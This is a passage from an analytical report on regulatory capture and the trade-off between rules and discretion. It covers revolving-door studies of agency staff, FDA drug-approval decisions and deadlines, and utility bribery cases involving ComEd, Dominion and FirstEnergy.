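The researchers' model predicts that staff are more attractive to employers when their agency can sue or write rules without outside approval, because such an agency has more to offer a firm. But the researchers caution that the comparison does not establish cause. Independence might encourage staff to keep the option of an industry job, or staff who want that option might press for more independence.

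Other differences between the agencies could also explain the pattern. Industries that lobby the 33 agencies pay an average of about $92,000 a year, compared with $84,000 for industries that lobby the others, so their job offers are more tempting regardless of the agency's powers. Pay scales also differ. The standard federal scale, which covers about 70 percent of the sample, stops at least $23,000 short of the cutoff, and ordinary staff can get close to the cutoff only at agencies with their own scales, such as the SEC. Several of the 33 are financial regulators with their own pay scales, legal independence and a rich industry to oversee. A comparison across agencies cannot show which of these features matters.

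Autonomy in these data also differs from an individual official's discretion, because it means an agency's freedom from the White House and the Justice Department. The FDIC has much of that freedom, yet the law prescribes fairly exactly what it must do about a bank that has almost no capital left. The clusters can form without autonomy, since two-thirds of the agencies that have them cannot file their own lawsuits.

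Changes within agencies over time give somewhat stronger evidence, because permanent differences between agencies cannot explain them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told financial agencies to write many new rules, and the researchers identified 25 agencies working on 451 drafts. Once an agency began this work, its staff became 6 to 10 percent more likely to earn just under the cutoff, with no similar rise just above it. So giving officials more power probably makes them more careful to protect their chances in industry. It is less clear whether it also makes them lenient, because Dodd-Frank gave banks many new rules to understand and thus a good reason to pay for expertise.

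### What limits on later jobs achieve

The usual remedy is to restrict what officials may do after they leave. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the financial crisis, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated. Existing American law mostly restricts contact with former colleagues, but former officials may still advise their new employer on how to approach the agency. According to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door*, FDA ethics staff pointed this out to two officials who had worked on covid-19 vaccine approvals and were leaving for the vaccine maker Moderna.

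Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their pay data to simulate other policies. In their model, officials choose how lenient to be. Leniency raises the pay they can expect in industry, but it may be discovered.

| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in the supply of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the one-year limit to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Abolish the limit | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Double the expected cost of being caught | −50% | −4.1% |

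Extending the limit achieves little because staff can escape it by staying below the cutoff, and a longer limit gives them more reason to do so. Monitoring is harder to escape, but it deters more people from joining because a government job becomes less useful as a route to a better-paid one.

The halving of leniency depends heavily on the model's design. The researchers assume that the cost of leniency rises with its square and the gain rises roughly in proportion, so an official who faces twice the cost will choose about half as much leniency, almost regardless of the data. They also assume that leniency raises an official's future pay, so the model cannot test the schooling hypothesis. The smaller figures are uncertain too. Drexel's LeBow business school summarises another draft in which abolishing the limits raises leniency by almost 3 percent instead of 1.7 percent. The ranking of the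 policies is more credible than the sizes of their effects.

Evidence on actual restrictions is also modest. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Law and Long, which found that limits on state utility commissioners temporarily lowered industrial electricity prices but did not affect household prices, and that commissioners served shorter terms. After a 2007 law restricted lobbying by higher-paid former congressional staff, a disproportionate number of staff moved into jobs below the pay cutoff, according to a research summary by PoliSciData. Those who did so were more likely to become lobbyists and earned more when they started. A sharp cutoff is easy to enforce, but officials can plan around it, as firms do with the rules that bind them.

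A broad ban would affect many moves that create no obvious conflict. Asaf Eckstein and two co-authors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found that 495 of the 6,430 directors and senior executives at America's largest listed companies had come from government. Only 128 of them had worked on their company's sector while in government. More than a third had joined their company within two years of leaving government, so a strict two-year ban on such jobs would have delayed many appointments.

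### Why the studies disagree

Part of the explanation may be who can see an official's work. Quid pro quo should be most common where only the beneficiary can see the favour. SEC lawyers argue their cases in court, often against firms that might hire them. A good performance impresses a future employer, while judges, journalists and superiors can see a weak one. Patent examiners decide many applications that few people besides the applicant will read closely. The applicant's law firm sees the examiner's name on every letter, so it knows who did the favour, and a bad patent may attract no attention for years.

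The heads of agencies, whose work is highly visible, fit this explanation. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) studied the leaders of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Those who had worked in the private sector both before and after their time in office regulated more and enforced more strictly than other leaders. Kalmenovitz also co-wrote the study of pay records, which found leniency among less prominent staff. But no study has isolated the effect of visibility, and these occupations also differ in pay, training and who hires from them.

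Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared how the same examiner treated different firms, whereas deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers who left with those who stayed. The difference matters because a regulator can be strict in general but lenient with one firm. The patent examiners who left showed something like this, since the patents they granted were better than average except when a future employer was involved.

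It also matters which stage of enforcement a study measures. deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pressed cases that the SEC had already filed, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues also counted how many cases lawyers brought. A lawyer who dropped awkward investigations but fought the remaining cases hard would look strict on the first measure and lenient on the case count.

Strictness does not always serve the public either. If firms pay for knowledge of complicated rules, officials who write rules can raise their own market value by making them more complicated, without doing any firm a favour. Duchin and colleagues find that leaders who moved between government and industry oversaw more complex regulations.

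The evidence on patents favours checking examiners' decisions over banning examiners from later jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a ban could keep talented people out of the patent office and might remove a reason to work hard. A second examiner could instead re-examine a random sample of granted patents, much as technicians repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. The first examiner would still decide each application, but the re-examinations would begin to reveal any habit of favouring one law firm.

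## Drug approval decisions at the FDA

Favours are harder to hide in drug approval than in patent examination, where few people would notice an examiner's favour to a law firm. Many officials examine each drug application, and patients, investors and journalists follow the result. The FDA's record offers evidence on both rules and discretion because its approval decisions combine a strict rule with wide judgment. Some proposals for overseeing AI models copy its approval system.

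### A fixed requirement and a loose standard

Outside emergencies, a company must get FDA approval before selling a new drug in the United States, but the standard for approval is much less definite than this requirement. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The FDA has traditionally taken this to mean at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Officials must also judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agency has no explicit criteria for such decisions, which makes it hard to tell undue influence from legitimate discretion.

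The standard is looser for serious or life-threatening diseases. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can accept an improvement in a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure such as the amount of a protein in a patient's muscles, if officials consider it "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must normally run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Herder (2023) recounts in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that the FDA devised this route without direction from Congress, under intense pressure from HIV/AIDS patients and activists.

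The confirming trial can take years. In May 2000 the FDA approved gemtuzumab ozogamicin for a form of leukaemia and left the design of the follow-up trial to the company. The trial began in 2004 and stopped early because it showed no benefit and some patients had died from the drug's toxicity. Pfizer agreed to withdraw the drug in 2010. A lower dose proved effective, and the FDA gave it standard approval in 2017.

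The FDA is reluctant to use its power to withdraw an approval, even when a trial fails. It forced the withdrawal of only one cancer approval for lack of benefit, for the use of bevacizumab (Avastin) in advanced breast cancer. More than 400 patients, relatives and others made submissions before the hearing, and one official described the episode to Herder as "Armageddon". The regulations allowed a quicker procedure, but officials chose a long one to protect the decision from attack. Of the 93 cancer uses that received accelerated approval in the first 25 years, only five lost it. Another 16 lost theirs in about two years, once the system came under closer scrutiny.

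More recent results are better. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 new cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later gave 33 of them full approval, 11 left the market, and eight still had accelerated approval. But full approval does not always mean that patients live longer or feel better, because the FDA has let many companies use the same surrogate endpoint in the confirmatory trial.

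Congress has considered replacing some of this discretion with a rule. One bill would have withdrawn an accelerated approval automatically if the company had not confirmed the benefit within five years. The reform Congress passed in December 2022 requires the FDA only to specify the conditions of the follow-up study by the day it approves the drug. Officials still decide what those conditions are and whether to act when a company fails to meet them.

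### Deadlines that industry helped to pay for

Congress did limit the FDA's discretion over how long it takes to review drugs. Critics from the 1970s to the 1990s complained more about slow approvals than about rejections of good drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA aims to decide 90 percent of applications by a deadline. The deadline for standard drugs was 12 months, later cut to 10. For "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement, it is six months. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The law does not compel the FDA to meet the deadlines, but missing them could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

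The deadlines limit when officials decide, but officials can still reject any drug. To find out whether the deadlines affect the quality of decisions, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines applied, approvals bunched just before them. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992.

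The researchers then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs submitted from 1993 to 2006. They allowed for the year, the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. These drugs also prompted more safety alerts. Companies discontinued particular dosage forms of them more often too, but that difference could be due to chance.

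Carpenter had reported a similar pattern with two other co-authors, Zucker and Avorn, in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008, but the FDA found errors in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures covered drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs that the FDA approved near a deadline, 15 percent later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn completely, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's records lacked "a whole bunch".

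A few errors matter in a comparison this small, since those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the 2012 study with corrected data and added controls, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also written the agency's 2008 reply, so he was defending his employer's record, but the objection is reasonable. Reviewers may approve the easy cases early and use all the available time on the doubtful ones, in which case drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems even if nobody had rushed.

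Officials also seem to rush without a formal deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges later had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. How hard a drug is to review should have little to do with whether its review ends near a holiday, so this evidence makes it more likely that haste causes some of the harm. It also suggests that abolishing the official deadlines would remove only part of the haste.

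It is hard to say whether the deadlines amount to capture. Drug companies wanted faster reviews and helped to negotiate the terms, so the industry's intention is clear. But organised patients also wanted faster reviews, and delays can harm people who need new treatments. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the deadlines are capture only if they moved policy away from the public interest, and none of these studies compares the extra safety problems with the benefits of earlier access.

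The deadlines may have reduced favouritism between companies. Olson's studies, which Forrest and colleagues summarise, found that larger and more research-intensive firms received faster reviews before 1992, but that this advantage shrank after the fees began. Olson suggested that the fees might still lead the agency to favour the industry as a whole. Carpenter's studies found that company characteristics had already mattered little, and that extra staff explained the faster reviews better than the source of the money did.

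Herder is more critical, arguing that the fees drug companies pay turned industry from one interested party among many into one of the agency's main clients. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. Janet Woodcock, then a senior FDA official, told him that each review ends in a "fire drill". Staff then move on to the next application instead of settling the design of the follow-up trial. Herder proposes stopping the review clock for an accelerated approval until the company and the FDA have agreed on that design. His account suggests that partial rules generally lead officials to prioritize the work the rule measures and neglect the rest.

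### When the FDA departs from its advisers

Before deciding on a drug, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside scientists and doctors, which may also include patient, consumer and industry representatives. The committee meets in public and usually votes. The agency doesn't have to follow its advice, but ignoring it is visible and can be embarrassing.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's eventual action matched the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases that could be compared, or 88 percent. For new drugs, whether the FDA looks stricter or more lenient than its committees depends on how long after the vote one measures.

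| New drugs | FDA had not approved the drug despite a vote in favour | FDA had approved the drug despite a vote against |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 | 8 of 66 |
| By November 2022 | 5 of 147 | 20 of 60 |

After one year the FDA looks more cautious than its advisers, as an earlier study of votes from 2008 to 2015 also found. Over a longer period it looks more lenient, and it eventually approved a third of the drugs its advisers voted against. (The second row leaves out eight votes that later votes replaced.) The typical drug in this group waited almost two years for approval, and better evidence may have arrived in the meantime, but the FDA rarely called the committee back to review it. Advisers voted to wait for trial results on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, and the FDA approved both before those results arrived.

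The agency has also been asking for advice less often, with meetings falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Forrest and colleagues cite a study in which the share of newly approved drugs that went before a committee fell from 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021. This decline weakens the 88 percent figure as evidence of independence, because officials who choose when to ask can avoid the questions on which they expect to disagree with their advisers. It does not prove that officials were avoiding scrutiny, since meetings take a lot of work and the pandemic may have disrupted some of them.

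### Which outside influences have good evidence

Forrest and colleagues searched more than 10,000 records published since 1990 for studies of what influences FDA approvals besides clinical evidence, and found only 15 that met their criteria. The best-supported result, found by several independent teams, is that FDA decisions closely match advisory committee votes. But only one study tried to estimate whether the votes themselves changed decisions, and it found that stronger committee support made approval more likely and faster.

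The evidence on outside pressure is weaker and mainly concerns the speed of approval. Carpenter found that drugs won approval faster when the disease had more media coverage and when its patient groups were richer. He explains this by the agency's concern for its reputation, which can be damaged by delay when the public is watching, but also by approving a drug that turns out to be dangerous. On this account, the FDA may rush under pressure from patients and hold back when it fears a scandal, without industry directing it in either case.

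No study in the review tests whether the prospect of an industry job, lobbying of Congress or pressure from politicians changes approval decisions. Forrest and colleagues warn that this gap does not mean such influence is absent, because it is hard to measure. The research is also narrow, since Carpenter or Olson led eight of the 15 studies and ten of the 15 looked mainly at speed. Few took account of how good the clinical evidence was, and without that information it is impossible to distinguish a favour from a justified exception for patients with no other treatment.

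### Aducanumab and eteplirsen

The most disputed recent use of the FDA's discretion is its approval of aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 an advisory committee voted almost unanimously against the drug, citing doubts about its benefits and safety. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, using the accelerated route and relying on evidence that it reduces amyloid plaques, which are deposits of protein in the brain. Officials had told the committee that they would not rely on this measure. The drug initially cost $56,000 a year, and the FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to confirm that it helps patients.

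A congressional investigation found that the agency had followed an "atypical" process and had collaborated inappropriately with Biogen. The case supports a charge of capture better than most, because Biogen worked closely with officials to get the approval and the decision went against nearly all the independent advice. It is less clear whether Biogen's influence caused the decision.

Patients also pressed for flexibility. After the committee's vote, Alzheimer's patient groups held a "listening session" with the FDA's leaders. Peter Stein, who headed the agency's Office of New Drugs, said afterwards that patients were "willing to accept some uncertainty" to gain access to a drug that might slow the disease. Herder adds that the agency has its own reasons for flexibility. Some senior officials believe it should approve promising drugs earlier and learn more from their use, which also preserves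 the FDA's control over the process.

An earlier case supports this second reading. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, based on a 12-patient trial with a surrogate endpoint. A divided advisory committee had not supported approval, and all the scientific reviewers responsible for the clinical studies opposed it. Woodcock, who then headed the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. She argued partly that the manufacturer, Sarepta, "needed to be capitalized", because if the company failed, nobody might ever find out whether the drug worked. The reviewers appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who let the decision stand. Because Sarepta made the drug, Biogen's influence cannot explain why FDA leaders were already willing to accept weak evidence in 2016.

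But the two readings overlap. Drug companies fund some patient groups, and Forrest and colleagues list advocacy by such groups among the ways industry might influence the FDA. A leader who worries about a company's finances for the sake of patients also helps the company. The third part of Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that industry influence caused an appreciable part of the change in policy. Neither case meets it, though aducanumab comes much closer.

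A rule that banned surrogate endpoints would have stopped both approvals, but it would also have closed the route officials had created for people with HIV. A narrower rule could require the FDA to call its advisers back before approving a drug they voted against. The agency's leaders could still overrule them, but they would first have to present their new argument in public. For aducanumab, the new argument relied on a surrogate endpoint.

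### Political control since 2025

Since 2025 the pressure on the FDA has come more visibly from the administration than from drug companies. In April 2025 the agency cut about 3,500 positions, more than one in six, including those of senior decision-makers on drug safety and approval, according to the medical review *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. It still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, describes them as a problem for the drug industry as well. An agency captured by drug companies would be unlikely to lose the reviewers that company fees pay for. Staff shortages also make fixed deadlines more dangerous, because reviewers have less time for each drug.

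The agency's leadership has been unstable too. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026, and the resignation of his temporary replacement, Kyle Diamantas, took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The White House nominated Heidi Overton, whom pharmaphorum's *White House drops Heidi Overton pick for FDA chief* (2026) calls a "staunch Trump ally", then withdrew the nomination in November. The new acting commissioner is Sara Brenner, a White House policy aide who has held the post before. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts now expect no permanent chief for the rest of President Trump's term. The Senate has to confirm a permanent commissioner but not an acting one.

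The law gives limited protection against political pressure because so much depends on how officials interpret it. At her Senate hearing in September, Overton said she would "follow the law" on key decisions, according to Gardner (2026), in *FDA nominee Overton parries vaccine questions at Senate hearing*. But the law demands "substantial evidence," a standard under which a commissioner can either approve or reject many of the same drugs.

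Political control becomes harder to distinguish from capture when leaders can choose which companies to help. Makary launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot programme that gave selected drugs a very fast review. This gave companies a reason to seek the leadership's favour, and a president's appointees might reward firms for political reasons as easily as for medical ones. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agency appears to have quietly paused the programme.

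One older study in the review by Forrest and colleagues found that the party in power did not affect how the FDA used its committees' advice between 1997 and 2006. Researchers would need to repeat the study for the present period, and they may have less evidence to use. The FDA had begun to publish its rejection letters, but Liu reports that it appears to have paused this too. Without those letters, outsiders cannot easily compare approved drugs with similar rejected ones to check whether some companies faced a lower standard.

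## Electricity regulation in three American states

An American electric utility that dislikes a regulator's decision can try to persuade the regulator's officials or the politicians above them, as a drug company can with the FDA. It can also ask the state legislature to take the decision away from the regulator, which legislators did in Illinois in 2011 and in Virginia in 2015. In Ohio, a utility courted the legislature and the regulator at the same time, and its executives weighed the two against each other in text messages.

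### How a commission sets prices

Most households cannot choose who runs the power lines to their home, so a state commission decides what the local utility may charge. In a proceeding called a rate case, the company reports its costs for a sample year (the test year), and the commission decides how much revenue it may collect. That revenue covers running costs, the wearing out of equipment (depreciation), and a return on the money investors have put into the network. Dividing the total by expected sales gives the average price.

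Commissioners use their judgment throughout. They can refuse costs they consider unnecessary and exclude an investment as imprudent, meaning that a sensible manager would not have made it given what was known at the time. They also decide what return shareholders deserve.

Invented figures illustrate how much these choices matter. The company borrows half its capital at 4 percent and raises the rest from shareholders. It requests a 10 percent return for shareholders, and the commission allows 9 percent.

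| | Company's request | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs and depreciation | $300 million | $280 million |
| Investment that earns a return | $1,000 million | $900 million |
| Average return on that investment | 7% | 6.5% |
| Revenue the company may collect | $370 million | $338.5 million |

The company collects only 8.5 percent less than it requested, but it has already spent the money and still owes interest on its loans, so its profit before tax falls from $50 million to $18.5 million. Decisions that barely change a household's bill can remove most of a utility's profit, so the utility has a strong reason to influence whoever makes them.

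A formula rate settles many of these questions in advance. Prices change every year with the company's reported costs, and the return to shareholders follows an outside benchmark. If the law sets the return at six points above the interest rate on long-term government bonds, and that rate is 4 percent, shareholders receive 10 percent, whatever the commissioners think is fair. A rate freeze is cruder and keeps prices where they are.

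Price freezes and formula rates are both rules, but they give utilities different incentives to cut costs. A utility with frozen prices keeps every dollar it saves and bears every extra dollar of cost. A utility with a formula rate soon passes most savings and extra costs on to its customers, so it has less reason to economise. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the freeze is high-powered and the formula is low-powered.

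### Illinois

The rates of Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the Chicago utility, have at different times been frozen, set by a commission's judgment and set by a formula. The fullest account of these changes is in *United States of America v. Michael J. Madigan* (2026), in which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Madigan, who had been Speaker of the Illinois House for over three decades. The evidence on ComEd's finances came mostly from Scott Vogt, a ComEd executive.

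A state law froze ComEd's prices from 1998 to 2006. The company had to watch its spending closely, and Vogt helped prepare bankruptcy papers in case legislators extended the freeze. When the freeze ended, the Illinois Commerce Commission took over setting prices. ComEd asked for an extra $318 million a year and got $74 million. Vogt testified that the commission's reasons for allowing or refusing a cost changed from case to case, and that by 2011 it was refusing about $100 million of costs a year.

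ComEd then promoted the Energy Infrastructure Modernization Act, which introduced a formula rate and provided for $2.6 billion of network investment. The governor vetoed it. Around August 2011 ComEd began sending $4,000 a month, through a lobbyist's firm, to a former alderman allied with Madigan, who did no work for it. On 25 October ComEd gave a contract to a law firm whose partners included a Madigan fundraiser. The next day Madigan and a supermajority of legislators overrode the veto. Between 2011 and 2019 ComEd channelled more than $1.3 million to five of Madigan's friends for little or no work, and gave the law firm contracts worth over $1.8 million.

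The formula still left the commission some discretion. According to Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit news service, the 2011 law greatly reduced the commission's role in setting electricity prices. But in 2012 the commissioners interpreted some of its wording differently from ComEd, and their interpretation cut the company's expected revenue by $40 million to $50 million a year. ComEd went back to the legislature, which passed a clarifying law in 2013 over another veto.

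The 2011 law also had an expiry date, which Madigan's office had proposed and ComEd had accepted because the bill would not otherwise have advanced. ComEd therefore had to keep seeking extensions, which it won in 2014 and 2016. In early 2016 ComEd considered giving the law firm less work. Michael McClain, a lobbyist close to Madigan, warned that this would provoke a reaction from "our Friend", and ComEd renewed the firm's contract that summer. In December Madigan helped pass the law that extended the formula to 2022. The formula had reduced the commission's discretion over ComEd's prices, but the expiry date gave Madigan a recurring decision that was worth even more to the company.

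ComEd admitted in 2020 that it had tried to influence Madigan through jobs and payments for his associates. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets certain terms, ComEd paid $200 million and cooperated for three years. NPR Illinois (2023) reported that a judge then dismissed the bribery charge.

A jury convicted Madigan in 2025 on most of the counts that concerned ComEd. It acquitted him of two that concerned a seat on the company's board, and could not agree on a wider racketeering charge. The judge sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison and fined him $2.5 million. The Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions in April 2026 and called the evidence of the ComEd conspiracy "overwhelming". The US Supreme Court later declined to hear his case, according to CBS News' *U.S. Supreme Court declines to take up former Illinois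 House Speaker*.

The case against the people accused of paying him is less settled. In 2023 a jury convicted McClain, the former ComEd chief executive Anne Pramaggiore and two others. Dougherty reports in *Federal appeals court says retrial is on the table for ex-ComEd CEO* (2026) that the appeals court overturned McClain's and Pramaggiore's convictions because the Supreme Court had since narrowed the federal bribery law, and jurors might have based the conspiracy verdict on bribery charges that were no longer valid. The judges refused to acquit the pair and left prosecutors free to try them again. In August 2026 the trial judge suggested a retrial date in February 2027, but prosecutors had not yet decided whether to retry the case, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Possible ComEd 4 retrial up in the air* (2026).

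Madigan's conviction proves that he exchanged official acts for benefits, but the formula may still have been good policy and might have passed without him. A supermajority voted for it, and unpredictable commission decisions can discourage useful investment. The consumer group PIRG disputes the company's account, blaming ComEd's troubles on decades of mismanagement and saying that the formula guaranteed the company's profits. If PIRG is right, the commission used its discretion well when it refused the company's costs.

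Illinois has since restored much of that discretion. A 2021 law replaced the formula with performance-based evaluation, and the Illinois Commerce Commission (2025) withheld performance incentives from ComEd over a rollout it considered mismanaged. The same law let the commission investigate whether customers had paid for the bribery scheme. ComEd agreed to refund about $38 million, S&P Global reported, though the commission found that ComEd had not used customers' money to pay the criminal penalty.

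### Virginia

Virginia's legislature openly suspended the regulator's discretion, and no prosecutor has charged anyone with a crime over it. The State Corporation Commission used to review the earnings of the two big utilities, Dominion Energy and Appalachian Power, every two years. A 2015 law suspended these reviews and barred any change to base rates, the part of the bill that covers power stations and distribution but not fuel. The suspension was to last until 2020, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The Richmond Times-Dispatch's *Virginia Supreme Court upholds law freezing electric rate reviews* (2017) describes it as a seven-year suspension.

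Supporters said the law would protect customers from price increases. The law also required a utility in Dominion's category to give up recovering half of the outstanding fuel costs on its books at the end of 2014, according to the Code of Virginia. Critics replied that customers might pay billions of dollars for new nuclear projects and for profits that regulators would not have approved, according to the journalist Jim Pierobon.

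ComEd feared that a longer rate freeze would bankrupt it, whereas critics of the Virginia law thought that a freeze would protect Dominion's profits. A freeze hurts a company when its costs rise, but lets it keep the savings when they fall, because no review passes them on to customers. An outsider who knows only that prices will follow a fixed rule therefore cannot tell whom the rule will favour.

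Large industrial customers of both companies challenged the law, arguing that the state constitution gave the commission the power to regulate rates and that legislators could not take it away. The commission upheld the law by two votes to one. In September 2017 the state's Supreme Court agreed by six votes to one, because courts presume that laws are constitutional unless they plainly conflict with the constitution. Justice William Mims, who had helped design the review system as a state lawyer in 2007, dissented, warning that the ruling would let legislators block the commission's work permanently.

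Utility Dive reported in 2023 that Dominion had been the top corporate donor in Virginia politics for years. Environmental groups had long accused the company of using donations, lobbying and charity to control the legislature. Such influence can be legal and still meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. But to prove capture, the critics would have to show that legislators would have kept the reviews without Dominion's efforts.

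The legislature changed course in 2023 and passed two laws that returned power to the commission. One, the Virginia General Assembly's *VA HB1770* (2023), revised the provisions on reviews and on the return utilities may earn. The commission could not use its new powers at first because it lacked a quorum. Virginia's legislators choose its members, and a divided legislature could not agree on an appointment.

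### Ohio

FirstEnergy, a utility company based in Akron, Ohio, had a power-generating subsidiary that was losing money on two nuclear plants. The company also expected to lose revenue after a rate case due in 2024, a loss its executives called the "Ohio hole". The *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio describes what FirstEnergy admits it did about both problems.

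Between 2017 and March 2020, FirstEnergy and its subsidiary paid more than $59 million to Generation Now, a non-profit group controlled by Larry Householder, who became Speaker of the Ohio House in January 2019. The group did not have to reveal its donors. In return, Householder pursued House Bill 6, which became law on 23 July 2019. The law gave the nuclear plants a bailout of about $1 billion. It also guaranteed that FirstEnergy's local distribution companies would receive as much revenue from homes and businesses as they had in 2018, a year of high sales, no matter how much electricity they sold later.

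On 2 January 2019 FirstEnergy also paid $4.33 million to a company owned by Sam Randazzo, a lawyer. His selection as chair of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio became public a month later, and he took up the post in April. The money covered the remaining years of a consulting contract, but FirstEnergy had no legal duty to pay it then. The company admits that it paid so that Randazzo would use his position to help it. In November 2019, under his leadership, the commission cancelled the requirement to file the 2024 rate case.

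Randazzo had also been general counsel to a group of large industrial electricity users, whose interests often conflicted with FirstEnergy's. Organised customers like these act as a check on a utility only while their representatives are independent of it. In Virginia, similar customers sued to restore the reviews. In Ohio, FirstEnergy admits that it increased Randazzo's consulting fees in exchange for his group dropping its opposition to a 2014 pricing settlement.

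The executives saw the commission and the legislature as two ways to get what they wanted. On 31 January 2019 they feared that news of earlier payments would keep Randazzo off the commission, and the chief executive wrote, "Back to legislative fix for Ohio hole." A few hours later they learned he had cleared the selection process, and the company avoided the rate case without a new law. Ordinary procedure still slowed Randazzo down. In March 2020 the chief executive wrote that Randazzo would deliver but "cannot just jettison all process", and that people at the commission were asking whom he worked for.

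The $59 million spent on the speaker and the $4.33 million paid to the regulator bought different things, so the gap doesn't show that officials with discretion are cheaper to influence. ComEd also spent only about $3 million over eight years on Madigan's associates and the law firm. A statute is easier for the public to see and contest, though. Nobody had to run a campaign to protect the cancelled rate case. But when opponents of House Bill 6 tried to force a referendum on it, the scheme spent $38 million to stop them, according to ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme*.

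FirstEnergy paid a $230 million federal penalty, half of which went to a programme that helps poorer customers with their bills, and later paid $20 million in a state settlement. A federal judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison in 2023. The company's admissions do not bind the individuals involved. Randazzo said he had done his job "conscientiously, lawfully" (The Vindicator, *FirstEnergy to pay $230M fine*, 2021). He died before a jury could decide the state and federal charges against him.

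Two former executives, Chuck Jones and Michael Dowling, went on trial in a state court over the payment to Randazzo. In March 2026 jurors failed to agree after nine days, and a grand jury indicted both men again in June, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). One point of disagreement was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when he received the money. A former lieutenant governor testified that the two executives were still backing another candidate for chair at that time. That testimony fits poorly with the company's admission that the payment was meant to buy Randazzo's help as chair.

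### What the three cases can show

| | Illinois | Virginia | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the utility gained | A formula rate from 2011 | A suspension of earnings reviews from 2015 | A nuclear bailout and guaranteed revenue by statute, and a cancelled rate case |
| What the company admitted | Trying to influence the speaker through payments to his associates | No criminal charge to answer | Paying the speaker's group and the future chair in return for official acts |
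| What courts decided | The speaker exchanged official acts for benefits | The suspension was constitutional | The speaker was guilty of corruption |
| What remains unproved | The guilt of the former chief executive and a lobbyist | That donations caused the law | The guilt of the chair and two former executives |

Two of the utilities gained from laws that reduced a commission's discretion, and ComEd had campaigned for its law. This supports the argument that industry can capture the rules themselves. But ComEd went to the legislature only after the commission had used its discretion against the company. A utility with a generous commission has no reason to campaign for such a law, so a search for these campaigns will mostly find tough commissions. FirstEnergy wanted to avoid a rate case while it expected an unfavourable outcome, but it was willing to rely on the commission's discretion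 once a friend became chair. Even then, it used that discretion to escape a future review.

These three cases cannot show how common either kind of capture is. They cover only three of the fifty states, and they attract attention because something went wrong. Bribery also leaves better evidence than other kinds of influence. Federal agents recorded McClain's phone calls, and the Ohio executives discussed their plans by text message. A commissioner who allows a utility a slightly excessive return breaks no law and leaves no such record, even if the decision costs customers more than a bribe would. Estimating how often each happens would require a sample drawn from all rate laws and commission decisions, including those that utilities tried and failed to influence.

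### Who the commissioners are

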